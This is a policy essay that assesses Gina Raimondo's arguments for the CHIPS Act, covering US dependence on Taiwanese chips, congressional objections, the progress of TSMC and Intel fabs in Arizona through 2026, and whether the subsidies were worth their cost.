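Raimondo's case for the CHIPS Act rests on five claims: the United States depends on Taiwan for its leading-edge chips, that dependence is dangerous, companies won't build enough fabs in America without public money, the money would reduce the dependence, and the reduction is worth the cost. The evidence on fab capacity and likely losses broadly supports the first two, although the 92% figure is unreliable. But a country can depend dangerously on a supplier and still gain little by subsidising a replacement, so the case for funding also requires the other three.

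### The push to pass the law

On 27 April 2022, Raimondo urged senators to finish the US Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), an earlier bill containing the $52 billion for chips. She said chipmakers would "build here" if Congress acted quickly and "build elsewhere" if it didn't, according to Transport Topics' *Raimondo Urges Congressional Passage of Semiconductor Bill*. She also said she had spoken to the chief executives, and that they wanted to build in America but couldn't wait because demand for chips had risen 20% in a couple of years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Raimondo Stress National Urgency to Pass USICA, Address U.S. Chip Crisis*.

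Most of the rival countries Raimondo named were in Europe, and an Intel fab in Germany would reduce the world's reliance on Taiwan about as much as one in Ohio. Her testimony was therefore an argument about which country would get the fabs and jobs, and it doesn't show that Taiwan's share would stay high if Congress did nothing. A US fab does have one extra advantage, which is that no foreign government could restrict its exports in a crisis.

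In June, after the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers announced a $5 billion factory in the United States, Raimondo told CNBC that the deal "will go away, I think, if Congress doesn't act". Barrett (2022), in *Chip makers are refusing to build new semiconductor plants in the U.S*, reports that the company's chief executive had told her so directly. GlobalWafers makes the blank silicon wafers used to manufacture chips, not the chips themselves, so its factory could strengthen the supply chain without replacing any of TSMC's output.

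Raimondo tied the funding to Taiwan most explicitly on 24 July, days before the final votes. CBS presenter Margaret Brennan asked her why taxpayers should subsidise a profitable industry. Raimondo answered that the United States made no leading-edge chips and bought almost all of them from Taiwan. "90% we purchase from Taiwan," she said, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2022). CNBC had reported the 90% figure four days earlier, but only in paraphrase. She also compared US reliance on Taiwan to Germany's dependence on Russian oil.

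She also said the chips in precision-guided missiles came from Taiwan. Since much military equipment uses older chips, this is partly an argument for subsidising fabs that make them. Her department later set aside about $28 billion of its $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for leading-edge chips.

### Would companies have built anyway?

In 2022, most of the evidence that companies needed public money came from the companies themselves. Intel postponed the groundbreaking for a $20 billion project in Ohio until Congress acted. TSMC had announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and Mark Liu said the project would go ahead only if government could "make up TSMC's running costs difference between the United States and Taiwan". Firms hoping for subsidies had an obvious reason to say they needed them. Barrett notes that TSMC was already building in June 2022 without a federal grant, though with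 at least $200 million of public spending on roads and sewers. TSMC may have been expecting a grant, and it was asking Washington to make foreign firms eligible.

The cost gap was real. When Brennan said that Intel could produce chips 30% more cheaply in some other countries because of their incentives, Raimondo replied, "Absolutely." But in a February 2024 speech, published as CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024), she described grant negotiations in which chief executives asked for billions and settled for less than half. If they still went ahead with their projects, they had asked for more than they needed.

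In the same speech, she said that companies had announced $200 billion of chip investment since the act passed, before her department had paid any of them. She presented this as a success for the law, and the promise of grants and tax credits probably encouraged many of the projects. But the total doesn't show how much the companies would have invested without the law.

Later events suggest that customers mattered at least as much as grants. Intel won a large CHIPS award but announced in February 2025 that its first Ohio fab would not open until 2030 or 2031. TSMC moved the opening of its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Raimondo's claim was plausible in 2022, when TSMC's American costs were high and the boom in artificial intelligence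 (AI) had not begun, but it is a weaker explanation of what TSMC has done since.

### From passing the law to defending it

After Congress approved the money, Raimondo had to show that she was spending it well. In her prepared statement of October 2023, included in the Senate Commerce Committee transcript, she proposed two tests: whether the programme built a reliable chip industry, and whether the department was a good steward of public money. She also set a target of at least two new large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs by the end of the decade.

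In the February 2024 speech, she said she expected to beat that target and added a more ambitious one, that American fabs would produce about 20% of all leading-edge logic chips by 2030. "Today we're at zero," she said. To get there, her department would give priority to projects that could be operating by 2030. Leading-edge companies had asked for more than $70 billion, two and a half times the sum set aside for them.

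TSMC's award followed in April, with $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, Reuters reported. The grant equals about 10% of the $65 billion that TSMC planned to invest. The 25% tax credit could be a much larger subsidy, worth another $16 billion if all the spending qualified.

CHIPS funding had been law for 21 months when Raimondo gave the House the 92% figure on 8 May 2024. A week later, in her *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo* (2024), she asked senators for $11.4 billion in discretionary funds and $4 billion in mandatory funds for her whole department. The requests included $223 million for the bureau that enforces export controls and $175 million for centres that advise small manufacturers, but no new subsidies for fabs. The statement doesn't mention Taiwan. She had told her CSIS audience that the country might someday need a second CHIPS Act, but she wasn't requesting one.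 She used dependence on Taiwan to argue for CHIPS funding when she cited the 90% figure in July 2022, whereas in May 2024 she used the 92% figure to help explain why a programme that already had its money was important.

### Objections in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, accepted that dependence on foreign chips was a danger. He had co-sponsored a bill to give chipmakers tax credits, but he voted against the CHIPS Act because of its $52 billion in direct subsidies. He told the October 2023 hearing that the subsidies would lead to officials "picking winners and losers". Any company that builds a qualifying fab can claim a tax credit, while a grant programme requires officials to choose between applicants.

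Raimondo addressed this objection in her February 2024 speech, admitting that choosing companies was risky but saying "there is way more risk in doing nothing". That is a good answer to opponents of all support, but Cruz wanted a different kind of support. Her own account of the negotiations offers a better reply, which is that an official can bargain a grant down, whereas a tax credit pays the same rate to a company that would have built anyway. Grants can also favour leading-edge fabs over others. She valued the credit too, and said it was the reason her department could do so much with limited grant money.

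Other Republicans objected to the conditions. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who chaired the House Science Committee, agreed with Raimondo that chips were an urgent matter of national security. But in a written statement for the September 2023 hearing, he complained that some requirements were "clearly more about fulfilling a political agenda", citing childcare and the encouragement of unionised workforces. Brian Babin of Texas, who presided in his absence, said that "more expensive projects means fewer projects funded."

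Raimondo defended the childcare requirement at the same hearing, in reply to a Democrat who supported it. "I'm not doing that because it's a social issue. It's a business issue," she said, according to the House Science Committee transcript. She argued that fabs couldn't hire enough workers unless mothers could find affordable care. Members of both parties worried about a shortage of workers, so the argument has some force. But a company short of staff already has a reason to offer childcare, so it isn't obvious why the government needed to ask for it.

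The conditions on CHIPS funding had also helped Raimondo politically. In July 2022, when Senator Bernie Sanders called the bill a blank check to profitable companies, she replied that there were "many strings attached", including labour protections and a ban on spending the money abroad. A year later, Republicans were attacking her for imposing too many conditions.

Raimondo backed a proposal by Cruz and the Democratic senator Mark Kelly to exempt most of the projects from review under the National Environmental Policy Act. Federal funding made each project subject to the act, which Cruz said could delay a fab by two years or more. "We do not have years," Raimondo said. Biden signed a version of the exemption into law in October 2024.

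### What the targets would achieve

Charles Wessner, a CSIS adviser, doubted that the CHIPS funding was enough. He pointed out that TSMC had spent $30 billion on its facilities in the previous year and that a Chinese state fund had spent $41 billion. Raimondo said the 20% target was achievable with the money she had. She argued that America didn't need to match China dollar for dollar, because the big buyers of leading-edge chips were American.

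That advantage also makes the target harder to judge. If American companies bought 33% of the world's leading-edge chips, as they did of all chips in 2019, then 20% of world output would cover about 60% of their needs. If they bought 60%, the same output would cover only a third. In both cases, the fabs would have to make the kinds of chips those companies needed.

In May 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that the United States would have 28% of the world's logic capacity below 10 nm by 2032, up from zero in 2022, when Taiwan had 69%. Even if the entire American gain came from Taiwan's share, Taiwan would still have the largest share, at 41%. The forecast came partly from the trade association that had lobbied for the subsidies. The fixed 10 nm cutoff also makes the forecast look more favorable, because by 2032 it will include processes more than a decade old.

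### Production in Arizona by late 2026

TSMC now makes leading-edge chips in America, at least by the 10 nm definition. The table compares its December 2022 schedule (TSMC, 2022) with the status of its fabs four years later. The later dates come mainly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the fourth fab's status comes from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

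| TSMC fab in Arizona | Process | Plan in December 2022 | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Production in 2024 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Production in 2026 | Volume production due in second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16, a 1.6 nm-class process | None | Volume production due by end of decade |
| Fourth | Not given | None | Site preparation under way in July |
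| Fifth | Not given | None | Construction began on 4 December |

TSMC's first Arizona fab kept to its schedule, and the second is about a year late. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026, though GeekRadar points out that one device can contain several of them. The share of usable chips per wafer is comparable to that in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.

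Intel also makes leading-edge chips in Arizona, where it began producing processors in late 2025 on 18A, a process it considers a rival to TSMC's 2 nm. So America's share is no longer zero even at the newest nodes. But Intel has used 18A mostly for its own products, and a company such as Apple or Nvidia would need a long time to adapt a TSMC design to Intel's process and test it again.

TSMC's newest processes remain in Taiwan. Its 4 nm process is two generations behind the 2 nm chips it now makes in Taiwan. When the Arizona site starts making 2 nm chips, probably near 2030, TSMC should already be using A14 in Taiwan, a 1.4 nm-class process due in 2028. In April 2025, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that bars TSMC from taking a process abroad until it has a newer one running at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*.

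The city of Phoenix expects about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond to be in Arizona once the company completes the fabs it has announced. Most of the rest would presumably be in Taiwan. That would be a large change from 2022, but TSMC's American customers would still depend on Taiwan for most of their newest chips.

Packaging is another weak point. An AI processor isn't usable until a packaging plant has joined it to its memory, and TSMC only began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, reports that wafers from Arizona were still being flown to Taiwan for this step in May. The source is weak, but the claim fits TSMC's timetable. As long as Arizona wafers are packaged in Taiwan, a blockade of the island would also interrupt the supply of AI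 chips made from them.

### Equity, tariffs and the trade deal

In March 2025, President Donald Trump called for the repeal of the CHIPS Act, but his administration kept much of the programme and changed the terms. In August 2025, it converted $8.9 billion in unpaid grants to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. Sanders, who had wanted the public to receive shares in return for the subsidies, supported the move. Congress also raised the tax credit from 25% to 35%, which brought policy closer to what Cruz had wanted in 2022.

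With Taiwan, the administration relied more on trade pressure. A deal in January 2026 offered Taiwan lower tariffs and let chipmakers that build in America import some chips without chip tariffs. In return, Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, with another $250 billion to bring over the rest of the supply chain. In July, TSMC raised its planned investment by $100 billion to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade deal and mentions no new grant. But in the same release, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributes the increase to "strong multi-year demand" from American customers.

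At the December groundbreaking, Trump put TSMC's total US investment at $365 billion. TSMC corrected this to $265 billion, but a White House official repeated the higher figure, according to 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026). Even the $265 billion is only planned, and most of the fabs it would pay for haven't been built yet.

Subsidies reduce the cost gap between American and imported chips by making American production cheaper at taxpayers' expense, while tariffs do so by raising the price of imports for the companies that buy them. TSMC's expansion followed grants, tax credits, tariff threats and a surge in demand for AI chips, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. Raimondo has said she is glad the new administration built on the CHIPS Act instead of repealing it (黃, 2026, *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*). TSMC announced its first three Arizona fabs, the only ones with a published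 production schedule, before Trump returned to office.

### Was it worth the cost?

Raimondo declined to weigh the benefit against the cost. "I don't think we can put a price tag on it," she told CBS in July 2022, because national security was at stake. That April, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had said that chips cost about 50% more to make in America and that trying to expand production there would be expensive and futile. He was too pessimistic about whether the fabs would work. Chen reports that the first one was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. Chang may still be right about costs, since customers short of chips may be paying more for them.

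A rough calculation is possible despite Raimondo's reluctance. Bloomberg Economics' estimate of a 3.2% loss from a year-long blockade comes to about $900 billion for the United States. If the chance of such a blockade during the fabs' working lives were 10%, the expected loss would be $90 billion, and the $39 billion in incentives would have to prevent 43% of it to pay for themselves. With the McKinsey study's estimate of $2.5 trillion, they would need to prevent only 16%. Including the tax credits would raise both thresholds, while including any military benefit or peacetime gain would lower them.

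The higher threshold looks hard to reach because part of the loss in a blockade would come from older Taiwanese chips, which leading-edge fabs in Arizona don't replace. The lower threshold looks achievable if the fabs and packaging plants open as planned, but much depends on when a blockade begins. If one began in 2027, Arizona could supply TSMC's 4 nm wafers, Intel's processors and perhaps the first 3 nm wafers, but none of TSMC's 2 nm chips.
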